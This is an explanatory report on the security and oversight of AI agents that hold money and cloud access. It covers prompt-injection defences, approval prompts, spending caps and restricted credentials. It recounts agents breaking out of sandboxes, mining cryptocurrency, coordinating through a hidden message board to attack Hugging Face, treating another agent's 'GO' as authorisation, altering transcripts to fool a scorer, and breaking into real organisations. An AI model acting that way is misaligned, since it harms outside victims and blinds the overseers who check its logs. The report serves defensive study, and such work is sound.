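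A classifier that checks the agent's actions has a different weakness. It compares each action with the user's request, so it should stop an agent that was supposed to rent a server from forwarding emails. But it may miss the redirected purchase unless it has information about which sellers are genuine, because the agent is still paying for something described as what the user asked for, a small server in New York.

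Other designs try to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. PYMNTS mentions two from Microsoft, Spotlighting and FIDES. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can recognise it more easily, though the model may still obey instructions in it. FIDES tracks where data came from and enforces rules on what the agent may do with it.

The strictest approach is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the server job, one model would be given only the user's request and would write out the steps: get prices from three named companies, choose the lowest, rent that server. A second model, with no tools, would read each company's page and return only a price. An attacker who controlled one of those pages could still win the order with a false price, but couldn't add a fourth company or get the agent to open the user's email.

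This works well when the user can name the companies in advance, but badly when the agent has to work out its next step from what it reads, as it usually does on the web. If a page says that New York is sold out, an agent with a fixed plan has to stop or go back to the user. Developers can let the first model see the page and revise the plan, but then the untrusted text influences the plan again.

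### Rare attacks or limited damage

Some people at AI companies think prompt injection is close to manageable. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and said that this excited him more than its other test scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic has acted on that confidence by letting Claude in Chrome, which used to need approval for every action, take actions on its own if its classifier labels them safe. Users can switch this off.

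Others think permissions should be set on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. Willison wrote in 2025 that he had trouble imagining when letting a browser agent act alone would be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Darinor argues that browser security now depends on the agent, which has no principled defence. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

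Attack rates have fallen far since Willison's remark, and a rate well under 1 percent may be good enough for reading the news or filling in a form. His point holds up better when the agent handles money. In the formula for expected loss, the developer can try to lower p, but nobody knows p for next month's attacks. Opus 4.5's p appeared to be 1.4 percent until somebody wrote better attacks. The user can set A, or at least a limit on what the agent can ever send, and knows what that limit is. Cutting the money in a wallet from $5,000 to $20 makes the largest possible loss 250 times smaller for any attack, including new ones.

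The model's resistance to attacks still matters. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from forwarding an email, and a limit of $20 would allow a $6 payment to a fake hosting company.

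## 2025 and 2026: agents that caused harm without an attacker

An agent can delete the wrong server even if no attacker has misled it. It may misuse access that its owner gave it, or misunderstand what the owner wanted. In the best-documented cases of 2026, however, agents obtained access that nobody had given them, usually while trying to finish a difficult test. Most of those agents ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers get, so the cases are better evidence of what agents can do than of what users should expect.

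### Deleting more than the user asked

In the simplest accidents, an agent does damage using only a valid login. In 2024, an agent with SSH access to a computer belonging to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, changed the system and left it unusable. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a report in which an agent admitted deleting and archiving large numbers of emails against explicit instructions. That account is second-hand, and the agent's admission isn't very good evidence either, since agents also make up things they have done. Confirmation that the emails were missing would be stronger evidence.

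In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured such accidents under controlled conditions. They made 45 new versions of 40 OSWorld tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. They kept the user's instructions the same but made it easy for the agent to do damage along the way. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the researchers added visits to other sites, which the agent might wrongly delete as well. A program then checks whether the agent finished the task and left everything else intact.

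The agent finished all 45 tasks, but in 17 of them (37.8 percent) it broke at least one of the added safety conditions. An ordinary benchmark would have scored all 45 runs as successes. The agent did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something. The researchers put a hazard in every task, so 37.8 percent is not an accident rate for everyday use. They also tested only one agent, on a model from 2025.

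Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tested several guardrails, which are models that check actions before the agent takes them, as Anthropic's classifier does. They used 324 actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, classifying 79.9 percent correctly. It correctly classified all 49 actions from normal OSWorld runs but only about half of the 58 from the tasks with added hazards.

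When the same guardrail supervised whole tasks, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 and safe completions stayed at 28. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have finished safely.

This result is disappointing but not very surprising. The guardrail receives the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action. Clearing the history looks like a sensible response to a request to clear it, and the guardrail can flag the action only if it detects what else is on the list, which the agent has just missed on the same screen.

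### Ordinary requests with harmful results

The benchmark that Ding and colleagues used for their phishing tests has 300 tasks, and in 141 of them the harm comes from the agent's own actions rather than from a hostile site or pop-up. For example, a user asks the agent to forward a document to someone outside the company, and the document contains confidential passwords.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 62.4 percent of these 141 tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so on 40.4 percent. Under the same assumptions as for the phishing results, the rates for a single run would be nearer 28 and 16 percent. Some of the tasks involve fraud, misinformation or harassment, which most people wouldn't consider accidental.

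The agents caused much less harm when the researchers reworded the instructions to ask for it openly. This suggests that the models could often recognise the harm but didn't check for it when the request seemed innocent.

When one copy of Sonnet planned the job and handed pieces of it to another copy, the failure rate on the 141 tasks rose from 62.4 to 87.9 percent. The researchers attribute the increase to the splitting itself, because the agent doing the clicking sees only a small instruction such as "attach this file". The reason to be careful got lost when the work was handed over, just as ARC Evals' agents lost passwords in 2023 when they passed work to subagents.

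### A model in training that mined cryptocurrency

In the cases so far, the agent was working on its task. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a model called ROME, describes an agent that used its developers' computers for something nobody had asked it to do.

ROME's developers were training the agent by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that earn a reward. It was allowed to use tools and run code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic was typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which people earn new coins by having their computers do calculations for a network.

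The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in. But the alerts kept returning at times when the agent was running code, and its logs showed that it had started the activity itself. It had diverted some of the team's GPUs, the expensive chips used for training, to mining cryptocurrency. It had also made network connections that the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

The firewall's records match the agent's logs, which is good evidence that the agent did this. Why it did so is much less clear. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, meaning a by-product of pursuing some other goal, but mining coins doesn't help fix a bug. The agent might have tried many different commands and happened to run a mining program, since such programs are common in public code. *Let It Flow* doesn't report how much the agent mined or who would have received the coins,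 so its account is weak evidence that an agent wanted money.

The developers responded with new training data. They hid unsafe shortcuts, such as changing a protected system file, in ordinary programming tasks and added examples of an agent completing the work safely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. Each requires the agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, although they could install software through an internal service.

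OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days to study the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 8. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another through the software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

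Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had already obtained their flags by a shortcut, but they had read that the scorer would also check their method, and they attacked Hugging Face to get around that check. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents' scores did not improve.

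An agent can mistake another agent's message for permission. In one case, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned, correctly, that the user had asked it to attack a test program and not an outside company. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second agent had no more authority than the first.

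Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents on the message board as the attack grew, and more than 90 percent of them joined in.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, when the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20.

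OpenAI could have caught this much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed the software service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response didn't know the message board existed or how much it mattered, and the agents soon made another one.

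Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training and tightened the isolation of its sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. When the monitor raises the most serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have detected the agents more than a day before they entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

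Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, agents had altered some entries to show a different command from the one they had run. The changes were small and seemed intended to fool the scorer, not people, but a person checking those transcripts later would also have seen the false commands.

### Real companies mistaken for targets

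OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

The agents' task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. According to their prompt, the network was a simulation with no internet access. But the agents did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

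Claude Opus 4.7 was the agent in four of the six runs. The fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the agent broke into the real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this did not make it stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. The model had initially reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the date was 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it determined that the company was not part of the exercise.

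Mythos 5 also tried to get money to pay for a phone number so that it could register an account. It failed to get any and eventually managed without the number. An agent with a funded wallet might have bought one, which is a good reason not to give an agent money that its task doesn't require.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of the intrusions. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed them. The company is expanding its monitoring of test runs and checking its outside contractors more carefully.

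Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is fairly convincing for the research model, which stopped when it understood the situation, though later than Anthropic would have liked. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued even though it understood the situation.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

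AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would show what a capable attacker could do. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not have to get around any restrictions to go online. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that instruction hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

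In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

This went on from July 25 until July 28, when the institute's general security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff shut down the runs within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases avoiding harm depended on somebody being alert. It is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

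### A search for medicine statistics

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. It was supposed to use published statistics. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, the agent couldn't get the figures in the normal way, so it exploited a flaw in the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened internal files. It did not obtain any individual patient's records.

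OpenAI found the incident while reviewing its models' past activity. TechRadar gives both July and mid-August as the date of discovery, but either way the company waited more than three weeks before notifying the Australian government on September 10. Its short email described a security vulnerability in the service. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also misused other Australian government services, including one with fire records and one with health survey data.

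The delay has drawn more criticism in Australia than the break-in alone probably would have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers emails and text messages that show the concern in Canberra. OpenAI has since admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

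This case is the most relevant to people who use agents for everyday tasks. The user's request was harmless and didn't involve security. A person who couldn't find the figures would probably have written to the department or given up.

### Why the agents went too far

Unclear instructions contributed to some of these cases. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have used the internet if the prompt had explained which systems belonged to the exercise. But the instructions in OSGuard were clear, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were going beyond their task before they did it. A better prompt is less likely to help with an agent that understands its job and continues anyway than with one that has misunderstood it.

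Excessive permissions matter most when an agent causes an accident using access it already has. An agent that misunderstands its task can't delete a server with a DigitalOcean token that doesn't allow deletion. Narrower permissions would have helped less in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, where agents got past the restrictions. A restriction works only if the agent can't find a flaw in the software that enforces it, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym to test how well its models find such flaws.

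Faulty isolation explains how agents in a test could reach real companies, but not why they kept going. Anthropic's incidents come closest to a pure isolation failure, since the agents were mostly doing what the exercise required, but on the wrong machines. The UK institute chose to have an open connection, and most of the 122 runs had no such problems.

The remaining possible explanation is training. Reinforcement learning could produce what the UK institute saw if it rewards an agent for finishing a task and gives little weight to how it does so. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that the wisher never intended.

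OpenAI has the best evidence for this explanation. It reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack and found that the agent increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. However, OpenAI did this analysis itself, after the fact. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, which METR says could take weeks or months.

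The difficulty of the tasks also played a part. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

An agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to look for help, so this ratio can't separate the effect of training from the effect of being stuck. The two probably work together. The UK institute also found that some of its prompts had misled agents into thinking there was no legitimate solution, but in other runs agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

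OpenAI now rewards models in training for reporting that a task is broken or impossible. Such reports would be useful in ordinary work too. For example, an agent asked for a $6 DigitalOcean server in New York should tell the user and stop if none are left. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

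None of these explanations fits ROME's mining very well. The agent's instructions didn't mention mining, and there is no obvious way that mining could have earned it a reward.

### How often this happens

Some of these studies and reviews counted all the runs they examined, and others didn't. The shares below differ enormously because the conditions did.

| Source | What it counted | Cases | Out of | Share |
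|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Runs that broke into a real organisation | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all models | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Tasks completed unsafely | 17 | 45 | 37.8% |
| Ding and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus | Tasks with harm in any of three runs | 57 | 141 | 40.4% |

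Anthropic's share is only partly reassuring, because most of its cybersecurity environments aren't connected to the internet, and agents in those environments couldn't break into an outside organisation. The share could be far higher among runs with an open internet connection.

The UK institute's figures have a different problem because the runs weren't independent. Some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them, so one agent's behaviour may have led to several of the ten cases. The agents in the Hugging Face attack weren't independent either. Most of the 700 joined an attack that others had started, so counting 700 separate decisions to attack would be misleading, but counting a single event would hide how readily they joined.

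For the email deletions, the mining and the Medicare case, the published accounts don't give a usable total. Suppose agents do N jobs, each has a probability p of causing harm, and somebody notices and reports a share d of the harmful ones. The expected number of reported cases is

I = N × p × d

We can't work out how often agents cause harm from reports alone, because we don't know what share of cases people notice. If ten cases were reported from ten million jobs, the harm rate would be one in a million if people noticed every case, but one in 10,000 if they noticed only one case in 100.

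d is probably well below 1, since two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed. It also changes over time. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April 2026, but the company looked for such cases only after OpenAI's announcement in July. Developers had started to search by then, so the cluster of reports that summer doesn't show that agents suddenly became more dangerous.

Safeguards make it even harder to apply these figures to ordinary users. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise other systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. The test used cybersecurity tasks, so this reduction may not apply to an agent looking up medicine statistics or deleting old servers.

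## Oversight by the account holder: approvals, spending limits and restricted credentials

In 2023, ARC Evals' staff supervised their own agents. When companies began selling agents to the public, they passed much of that job to the customer, whose agent was supposed to ask before buying something or sending an email. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people approve almost everything an agent asks for. Companies now rely more on automatic checks and on enforced limits, which a system outside the model applies and the model can't change. Enforced limits work well for controlling spending, but an agent can also do a lot of damage without spending money.

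### When an agent stops to ask

OpenAI sorted the actions of Operator, its January 2025 browser agent, by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily they could be reversed. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent was supposed to ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It refused some tasks outright, including bank transactions and buying shares.

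When a site required a password or card details, Operator asked the user to take over the browser, and OpenAI promised not to take screenshots while the user was in control. On some sites, such as email services, the user also had to watch Operator work, and it paused if the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI trained Operator's model to decide when to ask for confirmation. In a test with 607 tasks, it asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91 percent for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, and 100 percent before financial transactions. That is a good result for payments, but training, unlike an enforced limit, doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask, and an agent that has misunderstood what it is doing may not realise that it should. ChatGPT agent also sometimes went ahead when the user didn't respond to a request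 for feedback, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

OpenAI has replaced both products with ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser. In July 2026, OpenAI told users to use the cloud browser only on public sites that required no login or payment. The browser can now sign in and, on some sites, pay. By default, it requests the user's approval before visiting a new website, booking or paying, and a second model checks each login request for signs of phishing before the user sees it.

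OpenAI seems to have dropped the rule about watching. It doesn't mention the rule in its instructions for the cloud browser, and a task can continue after the user has closed the computer, pausing only when the agent needs an answer.

Anthropic is stricter about money. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, in which Claude asks before each action, has its actions reviewed by an automatic check, or skips approvals. In all three, Claude is not allowed to make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files, so under these rules it can't rent the DigitalOcean server even if the user wants it to. But in the last mode "nothing checks its actions automatically", which suggests that the ban depends largely on the model's training.

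### Whether people read the requests

OpenAI tried Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The agent made 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to undo within minutes, but the other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medicine on the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation reduced the risk by about 90 percent.

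That estimate presumably assumes that users notice a mistake when the agent asks about it. If the agent asks with probability a, and the user then catches the mistake with probability c, the share of mistakes that confirmation prevents is

s = a × c

With a at 92 percent and a user who catches everything, s is 92 percent, close to OpenAI's figure.

In practice, c may be much lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

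If Operator's users had been equally inattentive, confirmations would have prevented only about 12.5 percent of its mistakes. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for shopping. A request to buy one small server in New York for $6 is easier to understand than a line of code, and the testers weren't risking their own files or money. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the study to promote its alternative to manual approval. A similar experiment with purchases would be more useful here.

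Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which is little cause for concern by itself because most commands are harmless. It is more worrying that 62 percent of these users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. Frequent requests can therefore protect people less than occasional ones, because users get tired of them and turn them off.

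### Fewer and clearer requests

An agent that constantly asks for approval also defeats much of its purpose. When Operator came out, Sherwood News predicted that supervising it would probably take longer than doing the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the tool's older default didn't let a user start a large job and walk away. Agents may also ask too little. Futurism quotes an early Operator user who complained that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

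One reply is that agents should ask less often, and about things people care about. Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans it proposes before starting work. This suggests that they read the plans, but not that they would catch a dangerous one, since some may just prefer another approach. The older version of Claude's Chrome side panel asks users to approve a plan listing the websites Claude will use and what it intends to do. The newer version has no such plan, which may be a step backwards.

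Approval requests have to be ones that a person can judge, as well as infrequent. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands. Operator, for instance, made mistakes when copying Bitcoin addresses from the screen. To catch such a mistake, a user would have to compare long strings of random characters, and most people won't. It is easier to check the address once, save it under the seller's name, and then ask the user to approve a payment to that seller.

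Some products let users choose how often they are asked for approval. For actions in connected apps, OpenAI may let the user approve future low-risk actions on the same account in advance, while still requiring confirmation for riskier ones.

Anthropic has gone further by replacing most approval requests with a classifier, the "auto mode" it also uses against prompt injection. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point, while adding a great many interruptions.

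Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

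The classifier is separate from the agent, but it can still misjudge an action. The test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the guardrails in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's study did badly when the danger depended on a detail elsewhere on the screen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried a set of artificial attacks, and the classifier missed 7 percent of them even after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

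### A shop with people in the loop

Routing an agent's purchases through a person doesn't help much if that person has no reason to object. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Its email tool couldn't reach real wholesalers, so its orders went to staff at Andon Labs, an AI testing company, who supplied the goods and restocked the shelves.

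The agent lost money anyway. It lost the most by buying a lot of metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and selling them below cost. Andon Labs' employees acted as its supplier, and Anthropic doesn't mention them vetting its orders. A supplier normally checks that an order is clear and that the customer can pay, but leaves the customer to decide whether the purchase is sensible.

Other mistakes involved no purchase. The agent gave away discounts when customers pressed it, and for a while it told them to send payments to an account it had made up. Neither human approval of every order nor a spending limit would have prevented these mistakes.

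### Separating the decision from the money

With an enforced limit, the agent chooses what to buy, but another program controls the money. In *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, Airre and Lijour propose a design in which the agent can only suggest a payment. An authorisation program checks the suggestion against a mandate, similar to those in Google's AP2, that includes a list of permitted recipients. It also looks for a matching invoice or quote, and builds the transaction only after both checks pass.

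A prompt injection could still cause the agent to propose a payment to a thief. But the authorisation program uses fixed rules and doesn't take instructions from web pages, so it would reject a recipient who wasn't on the list.

The program also has to add up earlier payments, because a thousand small purchases can each be within a limit that their total far exceeds. If S is what the agent has already spent in the current period, x is the proposed payment and L is the limit, the rule is

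S + x ≤ L

The program must record each payment before it checks the next one. Otherwise, it could check two payments suggested at the same time against the same outdated total and approve both, even if together they exceed the limit. A similar problem sometimes occurs with simultaneous x402 requests, when one payment gets two deliveries.

Airre and Lijour would also split the wallet's private key into shares. If a signature requires three shares, and the agent and the authorisation program hold one each, the two programs can't sign by themselves. A person then has to take part in refilling the allowance or making a payment above the usual maximum. Routine payments come from a smaller pool of money that the programs can spend on their own. For a purchase as small as a week's server rental, a user could get much of the benefit more simply by putting only $50 in the agent's wallet.

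### Restricted credentials and protected servers

A restricted credential limits what an agent can do in a cloud account, much as a small wallet balance limits what it can spend. The DigitalOcean token for the server job, for example, has narrow permissions and lasts a week. DigitalOcean's own systems check these restrictions, so the limits don't depend on the agent interpreting its permissions correctly.

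A credential can also last for minutes or hours instead of a week. When it expires, the agent has to get a new one from a separate program, which issues it only while the job is still approved. This makes a copied credential less useful, though a thief could still rent a lot of servers in an hour.

Agents don't always choose the narrowest access. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode stopped it. It is safer to give the agent no power to grant roles or issue credentials.

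Separate accounts for testing and production further reduce the damage an agent can do. The production account runs the website that customers use, while the test account holds a copy with invented data. An agent with credentials only for the test account can normally delete only the copy. The separation fails if someone has left a production password in the test account's files, where the agent may find and use it.

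Many cloud services also offer deletion protection, a setting on a server or database that makes the provider reject requests to delete it. This helps when an agent runs a broad clean-up command that accidentally includes something important. In another of Anthropic's blocked incidents, Claude had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of GPUs in the middle of training models. But deletion protection is an enforced limit only if the agent's credential doesn't let it turn the setting off. Stripe's default cap of $100 a month per provider has the same problem, because the agent may be able to raise it. A backup in an account the agent can't reach is a sensible addition.

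The DigitalOcean token can't delete anything, so something else has to end the rental. A small program could do this without a language model. It would hold the only credential with permission to delete and, at the end of the week, delete the one server whose ID the user had given it.

### A billing alert is not a cap

A billing alert notifies the account holder that spending has passed a set amount, while a hard cap stops further spending. People can easily confuse the two because both may involve entering an amount in a field labeled "budget".

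If an alert goes out at A dollars, the account keeps spending r dollars an hour, and somebody responds after t hours, the bill will be

B = A + rt

Suppose an agent rents ten of DigitalOcean's $2,096-a-month machines by mistake. That monthly price implies a combined cost of about $31 an hour, so an alert set at $50 would go out after about an hour and a half. If the user is asleep and reads it eight hours later, the bill will be about $300. Usage records may also reach the billing system late, which would delay the alert and increase the bill.

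A hard cap would avoid most of this, but the cloud provider has to choose what to stop when spending reaches the cap. If it switches off everything, a business may lose its website because an unrelated experiment went over budget. If it only refuses new servers, the existing ones will keep adding to the bill. A separate capped account used only by the agent is a good compromise where the provider offers one.

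A cap on a wallet may not solve this either. If the cloud company bills at the end of the month, an agent can run up a $300 debt with only $50 in its wallet. The customer will still owe the remaining $250. A wallet cap therefore works best with sellers that require payment in advance.

### Wallets made for agents

Coinbase released Agentic Wallets on February 11, 2026, saying that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that users can cap spending per session and per transaction. A session cap does little to limit a week's spending unless the user also controls how many sessions the agent can start.

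Cloudflare's planned Virtual Wallets would let the owner set an allowance, a maximum transaction size and an allow list of sellers the agent may pay. Cloudflare gives the example of a company that allows each employee $100 a week for AI services. An employee who reached the limit could ask an administrator for more, and a person could review unusually fast spending. According to Fortune (2026), the money would come from a bank transfer converted into stablecoin. Fortune describes the limits as optional, and an owner who did not set them would lose most of the protection.

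As of August 19, 2026, the product had not launched. Cloudflare let customers reserve a name for a future wallet, but they could not send, receive or hold money.

Cloudflare argues that spending caps give agents more freedom, because an owner will worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000. This argument works well for services that cost a few cents to try, because the agent can compare dozens of them without asking the owner, who has already accepted losing the $10.

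### Fifty dollars a week

Suppose a user puts $1,000 in a wallet and lets an agent spend up to $50 a week, at most $5 at a time, with three merchants. An attacker then tricks the agent into trying to spend as much as it can. The table shows the most the user could lose directly in one week if the wallet enforces the rules correctly.

| Rules in force | Greatest loss | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
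| None | $1,000 | Anyone |
| $5 a payment | $1,000, in 200 payments | Anyone |
| $50 a week | $50, in one payment | Anyone |
| $50 a week and $5 a payment | $50, in 10 payments | Anyone |
| All three rules | $50, in 10 payments | The three merchants |

Only the $50 weekly limit reduces the most the user can lose. The $5 limit on each payment gives the user time to react, because the agent needs at least ten payments to spend the full $50. If the wallet sends an alert after each payment and the user stops the agent after the second, the loss is at most $10. The list of approved merchants prevents the agent from paying an attacker who doesn't control one of them. The agent could still waste $50 on useless purchases, but the user may be able to get a refund from an established company.

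A $50 weekly limit that resets at midnight on Sunday lets an agent spend $50 just before midnight and another $50 just after. A limit on spending in any seven-day period prevents this. If nobody notices the spending, the loss can still reach $200 after four weeks.

These rules would sometimes block purchases the user wants. The wallet would allow the $1.50 rental but block a $6 monthly bill for a server the user had decided to keep. It would also block DigitalOcean's $25 charge for setting up stablecoin payments.

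Airre and Lijour treat the choice of budget as a balance between such interruptions and possible losses. In their model, a budget of B dollars has a total cost of

C(B) = αB^(−β) + λB

The first part is the cost of interruptions, which falls as the budget grows, and the second is the cost of having more money at risk. The constant α sets the size of the first part, β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it falls, and λ is the cost of each extra dollar at risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest budget:

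B* = (αβ/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

For example, suppose the chance of losing the whole budget is 2 percent each week (λ = 0.02). If β is 0.5 and α is 14.14, the best budget is $50, which costs about $2 a week in interruptions and $1 in expected losses. A budget of $200 would reduce the interruption cost to $1 but raise the expected losses to $4. If the chance of losing everything doubled, the best budget would fall to about $31. Nobody knows these numbers accurately for a real agent, but the calculation shows why a budget can be too small as well as too large.

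The model covers only money in the wallet. A deceived agent could forward the user's private emails without spending anything, or delete the server that runs the user's business if its credential allowed it. It could also rent a $1.50 server from an approved merchant and use it to send spam. The wallet would record a small, valid purchase, but most of the harm would fall on other people. To prevent these harms, the user needs to restrict which accounts the agent can open and what it can do in them.

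### Watching, recording and revoking

A user may want to see what an agent is doing without approving each step. Cloudflare lets developers who use its Browser Run service watch an agent's browser live and take control if the agent gets stuck at a login page. Because "you can't watch every session", as Cloudflare puts it, the company also offers recordings of page changes, mouse movements and typing. The developer has to turn recording on when the browser starts, before knowing whether anything will go wrong.

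Logs differ in what they include. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the product's compliance records contained users' conversations with the agent but not its individual actions. A company could learn that an employee had asked for a cheap server, but would need another source to see what the agent had clicked. The cloud provider's records are better evidence of what the agent did, particularly since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered their transcripts. An agent shouldn't have permission to edit the log that people use to check it.

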